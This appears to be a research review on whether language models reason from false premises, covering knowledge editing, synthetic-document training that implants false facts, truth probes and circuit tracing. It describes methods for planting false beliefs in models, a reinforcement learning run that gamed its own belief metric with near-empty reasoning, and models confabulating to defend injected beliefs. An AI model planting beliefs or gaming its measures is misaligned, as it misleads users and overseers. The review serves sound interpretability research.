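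A premise can also be unfamiliar without being false. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia article introductions. They then made ten new versions of each introduction by replacing the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, under rules that kept the text consistent. For example, if the original gave a total for the dead and injured, the invented numbers still had to add up.

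All nine models did worse on the invented versions of the articles than on the originals. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, including 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. When the models got one of these questions wrong, they gave the original article's answer only 1 to 3.2 percent of the time, so they were not just reciting what they remembered.

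The result partly reflects difficulty with reading, since six of the nine models also did significantly worse on questions that only required finding a detail stated in the text. For the three models that Tighidet and colleagues plot in their main comparison, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose to about half, then partly recovered as the text became wholly invented. Text with false claims about familiar people and places thus seems to be harder for the models than text about invented ones, as one would expect if stored knowledge interferes with reasoning.

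More reasoning did not close this gap. GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points worse on invented text at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points worse at high effort, although the increase was not statistically significant. Unfamiliarity may therefore be a different problem from the content effect in syllogisms. It also complicates the Tarn experiment, because a model may draw conclusions about an invented animal less reliably than about a familiar one.

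### How large is the bias in newer models?

On simple syllogisms, the bias had almost vanished from the best models by 2025. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agree and when they conflict. Accuracy differed by 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. These models judged over 99 percent of the arguments correctly, so the difference could only be small.

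The largest differences that Poddar and colleagues report are less reliable. Half of their syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and they counted the conclusions of these as unbelievable. Given their counts, a model that rejected every argument would be right in 64 of the 82 cases where validity and believability agree but only 20 of the 78 where they conflict, a difference of 52 percentage points even if it ignored content. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest difference, 46.9 points, but it accepted only 16 percent of the valid arguments, so most of its apparent bias may come from a general tendency to reject arguments.

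The leading models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these, so simple syllogisms are probably too easy to reveal a bias in them. On other tasks, recent models still show bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. On conclusions that hold by default, its measure of the bias was 0.94 for GPT-5.1 and 0.67 for GPT-5-mini, but only 0.008 for Qwen3-32B with extended thinking. The last figure is consistent with the finding that reasoning before answering reduces content effects.

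*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Among answers that scored below 60, 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's and 30.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's strayed from the premise. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common, at 49 and 61 percent. These percentages cannot be compared with a content effect on syllogisms, because they come from long causal explanations graded by another language model. But they do show that a model can accept a false premise at the start of an answer and stop following it later.

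## Implanted false facts: do models reason from them, and do they represent them as true?

A false premise in a prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the model may stop using it halfway through an answer. Researchers can instead try to implant the false fact by changing what the model has learned. They can then check whether the model draws the conclusions that follow from it, and separately whether a truth probe classifies it as true.

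If the model reasons from the implanted fact while the probe reads it as false, the reasoning doesn't depend on the value the probe reads. If the probe reads the fact as true but the model concludes nothing from it, that value isn't enough for reasoning. If the model reasons from the fact and the probe reads it as true, the model may be reasoning with the truth value, but implanting the fact may also have changed the reasoning and the probed value separately.

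### Edits that do not spread

Some methods for implanting facts, such as ROME and MEMIT, look for the weights that store a single fact and overwrite them. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether such edits also change a model's answers about things that follow from the fact. One edit in their dataset, RippleEdits, changes Harriet Tubman's birthplace to Barnstable. Barnstable is in Massachusetts, so after a successful edit the model should also stop giving Maryland as her birth state.

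Direct edits often don't spread in this way. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests this is because ROME and MEMIT leave the old knowledge in place and redirect the model's attention so that it no longer retrieves that knowledge. Blocking one shared set of weights weakens the edits to many different facts, which would be surprising if each edit rewrote only its own fact. If an edit just stops one way of retrieving the old fact, we wouldn't expect it to change the model's answers about related facts.

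Getting a model to state a new fact is also weak evidence that the model has accepted it. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) forced an unedited model to begin its reply with "The answer is" and a false answer. When the model continued from there, it contradicted the forced opening and returned to the old fact.

Some later methods directly target the consequences of an edited fact. *ACE* (2025) edits facts that a model needs for multi-step questions, such as where a player's sport comes from. When the researchers disabled the last part of the edit, the activations for the new sport, basketball, stayed stable, but the activation at the final answer fell by over 40 percent. The edited fact seems to pass through the intermediate step, but the model could pass on the content "basketball" without representing anything as true or false.

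### Three ways to implant a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested implanted facts much more broadly. They measured what they call belief depth, which is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it like genuine knowledge. These criteria overlap with the standards for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed.

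Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts of four grades:

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |
| Before the training data ends | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
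| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |

The researchers implanted each fact in three ways, two of which were prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) and kept the one that worked best. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method built on MEMIT. It changes which object the model links to a subject, for example by linking "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to 450°F instead of 350°F.

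The third method, synthetic document training, is the closest to how a model originally learns facts. The researchers wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then turned it into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each document was about 500 tokens long, so Llama was trained on some 20 million tokens about one invented fact. The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped most with the egregious facts.

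### The cake baked at 450°F

One of the implanted facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. In the full version, they also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Slocum and colleagues class it as egregious, although a baking temperature is a much less basic fact than the law of gravity.

They tested whether the model used the fact in three kinds of task:

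- In downstream tasks, the model had to do something practical, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe.
- Questions about causal implications asked about a consequence without mentioning the fact, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery kitchen needs.
- Rough estimates put the consequence several steps away. The model had to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last, which in turn depends on how hot they run.

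The model trained on the cake documents used 450°F in its answers, even in the maintenance estimate. Across the 24 facts, both prompting and document training usually led models to use the implanted fact in all three kinds of task, though they used egregious facts much less reliably in downstream tasks. Direct weight editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed, perhaps partly because AlphaEdit links short subjects to short objects, and a detailed story about an election or a theory of gravity is hard to split into such pairs.

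The maintenance estimate looks like a strict inference test, because the answer should change by a predictable amount. Suppose a bakery has four ovens that cost $20,000 each. Replacing them costs $8,000 a year if they last ten years, or $10,000 a year if the extra heat shortens their life to eight. A model that reasons from 450°F should give the higher figure.

But Slocum and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, instead of scoring the figures. For estimates, the judge's instructions required specific evidence, such as a mention of the false temperature. A model that answered $10,000 without saying why would not count as using the fact, whereas one that mentioned 450°F and still answered $8,000 could.

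Their published answers about another implanted fact, that traders unconsciously favour prices at certain Fibonacci ratios, show why this matters. The models were asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes in psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for interest in such programmes and estimated $23 million. The model with edited weights never mentioned the effect and estimated $23.4 million. The researchers mark only the edited model's answer as not using the fact, but the fact made no visible difference to the prompted model's estimate. The model trained on documents estimated $66 million. Since such estimates vary from run to run, only a comparison over many runs could show whether the implanted fact raised the figure.

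A second difficulty is that the training documents may already contain the conclusions, so the model could recall them instead of inferring them. The documents are based on a description that includes the false fact's implications, and among 40,000 varied documents about baking at 450°F, some could well discuss oven wear or burns. One of the researchers' comparisons is consistent with recall. When they replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the tests of wider use. Varied text may teach the model to connect the fact with the rest of its knowledge, or it may just cover more of the test questions.

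### What happens when someone challenges the fact

When challenged, models abandon prompted false facts much more readily than trained-in ones. In one test, the system prompt included the line "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer from common sense. The prompted model then correctly answered that Kansas voters had defeated the abortion amendment, while the model trained on documents still answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent. Trained models also kept asserting their false facts in a debate with a second model that looked for contradictions, while prompted models often gave theirs up. The egregious facts were again the least robust.

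Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained the cake fact into Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and prompted it to question its knowledge. The model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F. Across six implanted facts, it switched from one version of the fact to the other while reasoning in 10 percent of cases or fewer. So the model still had access to the old fact but reasoned from the new one.

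However, the trained models often accepted a detailed account of the true facts when a simulated web search returned one. A search result that supported the false fact swayed an unmodified model about as easily. Authoritative text in the context evidently has a strong influence on models, whatever they learned in training.

The clearest example of a model using a fact without judging it true involves gravity. After training on documents about an inverse-cube law, a model used that law in physics problems. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

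Unlike verdict tests, which change the verdict, the training here changed the model's reasoning and left at least one verdict intact. The model may represent the law as true while solving problems and as false while checking text, just as truth readings can change with the speaker in a conversation. Or it may have learned the new formula as a procedure that it applies without using any truth value. Running a probe in both situations would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe classified the law as false even while the model was using it, the calculation could not depend on the truth value that the probe measures.

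### Two kinds of truth probe

For their standard probes, Slocum and colleagues fitted logistic regression to activations at layer 35 of the edited Llama model, using 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions on topics such as companies and plants. They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted facts, each with one option that matched the false fact and one that matched the truth. They counted the implanting as successful on a question only if the probe labelled the false option true and the true option false. This guards against a general drift towards "true", which would affect both options.

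By this measure, both prompting and document training made models represent all but the most egregious false facts as true. The result for prompting is surprising because the same models often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a critique of earlier tests for implanted beliefs, argues that putting a fact in the system prompt does not produce the kind of belief that matters, so a test that prompted models pass is a bad test of belief. This argument counts against both the standard probes and the task scores.

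The objection matters less for the question of reasoning, because people can reason from an assumption they don't believe. A model may need some way to mark what counts as true for the current text, and the standard probe may be detecting that mark.

The probes may also be detecting the answer the model is about to give. They were trained on multiple-choice questions in which the letter of the true option was the correct answer, and a model told to say 450°F will favour the letter next to 450°F. Jayabahu found the same ambiguity between the true value of a bit and the answer the model is supposed to give. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe readings dropped more for prompted facts than for trained-in ones, and the model's answers showed the same pattern. This would happen whether the probes detect the answer itself or a truth value that the answer depends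 on. The researchers also tested the probes on ordinary exchanges, but the probes misclassified the facts even in the unmodified model, so those results are weak evidence.

The stricter test is to look for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 true-or-false topics that they had left out of this training. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted true facts so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising that a fact came from synthetic documents.

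This probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were trained-in facts from the two most plausible categories: all five about events after the model's training data ends, and three of the five about earlier events. The probe classified all the subtle and egregious facts as false, as well as all the prompted ones.

The subtle facts are therefore the best example of the two tests giving different results. Models reason from the methane-absorbing concrete, and standard probes classify it as true, but a stricter probe can distinguish it from real knowledge. A fact does not have to fall on the "genuine" side of the stricter probe for models to reason from it, whatever that probe detects. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers ran the reasoning tests on the 70-billion-parameter model with one fact at a time and the stricter probe on the 8-billion-parameter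 model with 40 facts at once.

A stricter probe that detects a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it either. The researchers split such a probe into more interpretable components and found that some responded to false statements, while others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe could be relying on that quirk of the writing. Because the probe was trained on implanted and natural facts together, it may also combine several directions that no part of the model uses together, as a probe trained on both facts and conclusions can.

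Training on false facts can also make truth probes less reliable in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that truth becomes less linearly separable after such training. A probe score that moves towards the middle may then reflect this loss of separability instead of a change in whether the model represents the fact as true.

### A model trained to accept whatever fact the prompt contains

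Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, avoid one of the main weaknesses of the cake experiment. To get Qwen3-8B to treat any fact inside a special "facts" tag as part of its own knowledge, they trained it on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They then tested the model on facts that none of the training documents covered, so it could not have memorised their consequences.

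For example, the tag for one question stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. Asked how old Apple was, the model wrote that it remembered the founding in 1995, assumed the current year was 2023, and subtracted to get 28. Other questions were less direct. One followed the false claim that New York City is in the Himalayas and is the capital of Canada, and asked which city someone should visit to see the highest capital in North America.

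Sutradhar and Roger define the "belief rate" as the share of answers that use the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions about unseen facts, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average. On causal implications and rough estimates, the trained model came close to models trained on documents about a single fact, for every grade except events after the training data ends. When challenged, it abandoned the fact more easily than those models did.

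The name "belief rate" can mislead anyone interested in reasoning, because it measures both whether an answer uses the tagged fact and whether it leaves out the source. An answer that begins "according to the facts provided" and then correctly calculates Apple's age still contains an inference from the false premise. In a smaller experiment, the original model followed the tagged fact in 30 percent of its answers but did so without mentioning the source in only 8 percent. The gap was larger in Qwen3.6-27B, which after training used the tagged facts about 90 percent of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20 percent of the time.

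To make the model cite the tag less often, the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded it only if it acted on the fact and never named the tag as its source, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose further, but they warn that this amounts to training against their own measure. The model may have learned not to mention the tag without believing the fact any more than before. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model reached the maximum belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning.

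### Reading words of doubt from the activations

Because answers had become hard to trust, Sutradhar and Roger also looked at the activations, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation in a middle layer is pushing the model towards. For each layer $\ell$, a matrix $J_\ell$ approximates how changes in the activation $h_\ell$ affect the last layer. The model's own output step then turns the result into a score for every word:

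$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts activations into word scores. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words expressed falsity. Their list of falsity words had 15 in English, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 in Chinese, because Qwen uses both languages internally.

The table gives the average count in the middle layers at the end of the tag, where the model has processed the whole fact but not yet the question.

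| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False, unseen | 0.013 |

The models trained on one fact are the most informative. They stop reacting to their own false fact but still react to others, so the training did not suppress words like "wrong" altogether, though it lowered their count from 0.534 to 0.324. The count fell more in the models trained to accept tagged facts. For untagged false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, placed in the system prompt, it was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained models. Part of the low count for tagged facts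 may therefore come from a general loss of scepticism. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so an outdated lens does not fully explain the low counts.

A lens reading measures a model's readiness to use certain words, not whether the model represents a statement as true. An activation that pushes towards "wrong" may only show that the model is about to produce an objection, and a model can represent a statement as false without being about to say so. The reading taken before the question is less affected by this problem than one taken while the model is answering, but it does not avoid it.

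### Why the evidence is still correlational

Across these experiments, models that reason from a false fact also tend to represent it as true by some measure. But training changes weights throughout a model, so some changes can raise the probe reading while other, unrelated changes produce the conclusions the model draws from the fact.

Plausibility could also produce the correlation. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the unmodified model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question. This probability explained around 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their measures of success. A fact that fits what the model has already learned may be easier to reason from and to represent as true, even if the model never uses the truth value in its reasoning.

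Sutradhar and Roger checked, across 80 facts, whether the same model was more likely to maintain a fact through two rebuttals when its falsity reading for that fact was lower. In the model that had only the document training, the readings did not predict which facts it would maintain (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relation). This is weak evidence against a link, because nearly all of that model's readings were close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate. The model with reinforcement learning was more likely to maintain facts with lower readings (a correlation of −0.37). The original model had the highest readings and maintained the facts in 0.6 percent of conversations, while the two trained models had low readings and maintained them in 47 and 55 percent. This contrast is weak evidence for a link, because the original and trained models differ in so many other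 ways.

### Steering the fact back towards false

A more telling experiment would change only the truth value, leaving the trained model's weights and everything else it learned from the 40,000 documents in place. An experimenter could take the model trained on the cake documents, push its representation of "cakes bake at 450°F" back towards false, and ask for the maintenance budget again. If the reasoning depends on the truth value, the estimate should fall back to what it would be for ovens at 350°F. If the probe now reads "false" but the estimate does not change, the earlier agreement between probe and reasoning was a by-product of training.

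The practical problem is the same as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example. The question about the budget never states the baking temperature, so there is no obvious token at which to push. The models that Sutradhar and Roger trained could avoid this problem, because the false fact is in the prompt and the model still treats it largely as its own knowledge. Suppose the tag contains only the claim that Apple was founded in 1995, and the experimenter pushes the activations at the end of the tag towards false, then asks for Apple's age in 2023. A model that reasons with the truth value should go back to the 1976 founding date it learned in training and answer 47 instead of 28. An answer of 47 would be hard to explain as damage from the intervention or as a general leaning towards "false". Pushing an unrelated fact in the same tag should leave the answer at 28.

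The push should follow a truth direction fitted on facts unrelated to baking or Apple. Slocum and colleagues also steered trained models, but along the average difference between the trained and original models' activations on unrelated web text. Pushing further along that direction made the model produce text that resembled the training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied such traces in models trained on the same kind of false facts, including the one about cake. The average-difference direction appears to represent the subject of the documents, so reversing it might only stop the model from bringing up cakes.

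The strength of the steering also matters. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports that editing activations made a model misreport what its prompt had asked and defend the mistake in its written reasoning. Ordinary steering did not reproduce this, and steering strongly enough to change the topic took the activations outside their natural range. An interchange intervention would be safer. The original model represents the claim about 1995 as false, so the experimenter could copy that model's value along the truth direction into the trained model, if the direction still means the same thing after training.

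In the reverse experiment, the experimenter could give an unmodified model the same false sentence, shift the model's representation of that sentence towards true, and see whether its answer for Apple's age drops from 47 to 28. If it did, changing the represented truth value would be enough to make the model reason from a false fact, without training it on thousands of supporting documents.

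## Tracing how models solve small logic problems and two-step questions

Most of the experiments so far started with a truth direction and looked for its effects. Researchers can also start with a problem that a model solves, find the parts of the network that solve it, and check whether any of those parts handles a truth value.

### Swapping one variable of an algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a general way to trace how a network solves a problem. Researchers write down a small algorithm that might explain what the network does, propose where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented, and test the proposal with interchange interventions.

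Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two, stores the result as S, and adds the third. To test whether an activation holds S, they run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, and copy that activation from the second run into the first. If the activation holds S, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Copying an activation that the network ignores would leave the output at 6, and copying one that carries all three numbers would give 15. If such predictions are correct for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

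*Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines distributed interchange interventions, for variables that are spread over many neurons and may share them with other variables. Swapping only the value along a truth direction is a simple case.

The same test works for logic problems such as "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?" A plausible algorithm finds the rule that ends in C, looks up the truth values of A and B, and answers "true" if at least one of them is true. Otherwise it answers "undetermined", since C could be true for some other reason. Let $T_A$ be the variable that holds the truth value of A. The table shows what should happen when an experimenter replaces $T_A$ with its value from a run in which A has the opposite truth value.

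| Facts | Question | Answer before the swap | Predicted answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B false, D true | C | True | Undetermined |
| A false, B false, D true | C | Undetermined | True |
| A true, B true, D true | C | True | True |
| A true, B false, D true | E | True | True |

The last two rows are as important as the others because a swap that only made the model less likely to answer "true" would change the answers in those rows too.

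In an early layer, copying the whole activation at the one word that differs between the prompts would amount to editing the prompt. To show that the model uses a general truth value, the experimenter would have to copy only the activation's component along a truth direction fitted on other statements.

Geiger and colleagues applied their method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, an older kind of language model, got 88 percent right, and its activations partly matched the proposed algorithm. A weaker model got 46 percent right, and its activations did not match. The algorithm's variables were relations between phrases, such as "baker" and "angry baker", so this is evidence of structured inference but not of a truth value.

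### Thirteen attention heads for a two-rule problem

The problem about A to E comes from *A Implies B* by Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), who studied Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. After a few worked examples, the models write a short proof, such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C true." On problems with "or", Gemma 2 9B gets about 83 percent of the proofs right and Mistral about 70 percent.

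Hong and colleagues examined only the first word of the proof. To write "A" rather than "B", the model must already have found the right rule and checked the facts. If the question is about E, the proof should begin with "D" instead. They copied activations between runs with different questions and measured how far this moved the model's preference from one letter to the other.

The parts that mattered most were attention heads. Each layer has many of these heads, and each one selects certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. In Gemma 2 9B, the important ones fall into four families:

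- Rule-locating heads find the rule that the question is about. One of them puts over 85 percent of its attention on the letter that the rule ends in.
- Rule-moving heads carry this information to the token just before the answer.
- Fact-processing heads look at the relevant fact, such as "A is true".
- Decision heads focus on the letter that the model is about to write.

The researchers tested whether 13 such heads are enough by freezing all the other heads at their activations from a run with the other question. They then removed one family at a time from the 13. In the table, a score of 1 matches the intact model's preference for the right letter, and a negative score means the model favours the wrong one.

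| Heads that can respond to the question | Preference for the right letter |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 |

These experiments varied the question and kept the facts fixed, so they mainly trace the path from the question to the rule and then to the fact. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the truth values of the facts, and the fact-processing heads had the largest effect. The model's choice therefore depends on the stated truth values, and these heads carry at least part of that information. But Hong and colleagues mostly analysed which tokens the heads attend to. They acknowledge that they did not do a matching analysis of the vectors, so their work does not show whether the information lies along a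 truth direction.

They also found that the models reason lazily, meaning that these heads do little until the question appears. A probe that reads the end of the last premise may therefore find no conclusion, even if the model draws one soon afterwards. By contrast, three-layer models trained only on this kind of problem held part of the answer early on.

### Looking back at the words "True" and "False"

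Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 11 rules of logic in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The model must give the truth value immediately. Each prompt is paired with another in which one fact is changed so that the answer reverses.

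Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs in which a model got both answers right. When the facts came first, Qwen3 8B and 14B did this in about 76 percent of pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 38 percent and Mistral 7B in 35 percent. Random guessing would get both answers right in a quarter of pairs, so the Llama and Mistral samples may include many lucky guesses.

The researchers copied activations between the two prompts of each pair to trace how information moves through Qwen3 8B. In early layers, copying has an effect mainly at the words "True" and "False". The effect then moves to the end of the formula and, in late layers, to the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, attention heads at a letter inside the formula attend to the word assigned to that letter and copy its value.

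They grouped the attention heads by what the heads attend to. Fact-retrieval heads attend back to "True" or "False", transmission heads gather information at the end of a fact or formula, and splitting heads attend to commas. They then replaced the output of the most important heads of each kind with an average. The table shows how this changed the correct answer's lead (its probability minus the wrong answer's) in Qwen3 14B.

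| Heads replaced | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Random heads of no kind | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

If the correct answer starts with a probability of 95 percent and the wrong one with 5 percent, the lead is 0.90, and replacing 64 fact-retrieval heads reduces it to only 0.16. Heads are less clearly specialised in the other two model families. In Llama, replacing eight heads of any kind did about as much damage as replacing 64, and Mistral also did much worse when the researchers replaced random heads.

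The models also kept using the words "True" and "False" in late layers, after most of the information had moved elsewhere. They did this more on harder rules (average correlation 0.45). One explanation is that on a hard problem the model returns to the original facts because it has failed to store an intermediate result.

### A truth value or a copied word?

In these problems, the models seem to copy a value from the prompt. Neither study tested whether the copied value lies along the direction that separates true statements such as "Paris is in France" from false ones such as "Paris is in Germany".

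There is reason to doubt that the algorithm uses a truth direction for sentences. Once the prompt states that A is false, the *sentence* "A is false" counts as true, while the value assigned to A is "false". A truth direction should put this sentence on the true side, but the algorithm needs the opposite value. The algorithm uses "true" and "false" only as labels, so a model could solve "If A or B is red, C is red" by the same kind of lookup. If the same heads solved both versions, it would be hard to maintain that they handle truth in particular.

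A better test would use a rule such as "If Paris is in France, the lamp is on." The prompt doesn't contain the word "true" for the model to copy, so the model has to evaluate the condition itself. An experimenter could then change the condition to "Paris is in Germany", copy the value along a truth direction from that run into the original run, and check whether the model stops concluding that the lamp is on.

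Values that a model infers need to be tested separately from values it is given. In Jayabahu's game with a secret bit, the direction for a stated bit did not transfer reliably to an inferred one. Chen and colleagues' two-step problems also require the model to derive a variable's value, but the study did not determine in what form the model represents that value.

### A syllogism solved by suppressing a word

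Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a mechanism in which a truth value could play even less of a role. They gave GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 345 million parameters, prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave "C" a higher probability than "B".

Early in the network, some heads favour "B" because "all A are" was followed by "B" earlier in the prompt. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises. A head in layer 11 then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, so the model predicts C. Averaging the outputs of these heads made the model worse, while keeping only these heads and averaging all the others restored its original performance.

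This procedure gives the right answer without evaluating either premise, and Kim and colleagues note that it differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference. It is also not very reliable, since GPT-2 Medium got only 67 percent of these syllogisms right, where guessing would get 50. The model reached 60 percent accuracy on only four of 15 valid forms of syllogism. Larger models do much better on arguments of this kind. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in several models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, though at a different token in Qwen 2.5.

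### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Factual questions can also require a step that the model does not write down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced one such step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They described its activations in terms of features, patterns that each tend to represent one recognisable thing, and drew a graph of how the features influence one another. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

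Such a graph is a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by replacing features inside the model. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for another state, such as California, the model named that state's capital instead. The model had therefore not simply memorised "Austin" as the answer to a question about Dallas. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar swap on the prompt "the opposite of small is". Replacing the features for "antonym" with those for "synonym" changed the answer from "large" to "little".

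In both cases, the intervention changes what the intermediate step is about without marking a statement as true or false. After the swap to California, the model continues as if Dallas were in California, which it presumably has learned is false. If a truth check controlled each step, it should have stopped this one. But the check may have already run, or the intervention may have bypassed it.

The two-step problems of Chen and colleagues provide newer evidence that models can work out an intermediate step without writing it down. Qwen3 14B got both answers right in 15,310 pairs. Only 9,523 pairs needed just one step, so it must have solved at least 5,787 of the 10,477 two-step pairs, or 55 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The letters have no fixed meaning, so the model could not have learned the answers in training, as it could have learned facts about Dallas.

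### Does inference run on content?

These results suggest a rival account, in which the model draws inferences from the content of statements and uses the truth direction only to assess the result. The model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin by using information about those places. Once it has a complete statement, it may also compute whether the statement is true, which helps it answer "true or false?" or decide how confident to be. Truth plays much the same role in the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues built, where it only changes the probability of a recalled answer.

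The account also explains how a model that Slocum and colleagues trained could calculate with a law of gravity that it could identify as false. It fits the finding that the truth of harder statements becomes readable only in later layers, but this is weak support, because a model that reasons with truth values also has to reach a conclusion before representing that conclusion as true.

The content account does not easily explain how a model handles premises that are doubtful or in conflict. "Tarn is a reptile" and "It is false that Tarn is a reptile" have much the same content, but only the first supports the conclusion that Tarn is cold-blooded. Similarly, a prompt might contain a note from Ana that puts a key in the red box and a note from Ben that puts it in the blue box. "Red" and "blue" are equally available to the model, so something other than content must determine which one it uses.

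If the prompt adds that Ben's note is false, a defender of the content account can say that "false" is one more piece of content, which the model can look up for each note as it looked up the value of A. This explanation fails if the doubt comes from the model's own knowledge. Suppose Ana's note also states that Paris is in Germany, while Ben's contains no obvious mistakes. A model that now chooses the blue box must have evaluated the sentence about Paris and used the result to judge the note. To test this with an interchange intervention, an experimenter could take the value along the truth direction from a run in which the note correctly places Paris in France and copy it into the run with the mistake. If the model uses that value, it should become more likely to choose the red box, even though the note still mentions Germany.

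The model might therefore use its truth representations only to select which content enters an inference, and not in the steps that follow. If so, intervening on truth directions should have little effect on its answer to the question about Dallas and a larger effect on its answer to the question about the key. Experiments that use only uncontested premises would then underestimate the role of truth.

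Kim and colleagues' experiments with syllogisms provide some evidence that the model uses additional heads when a premise is false. The heads they had found using letters were also enough for arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans". For arguments with false premises, such as "All people are blond", the model still needed these heads, but they no longer restored its full performance.

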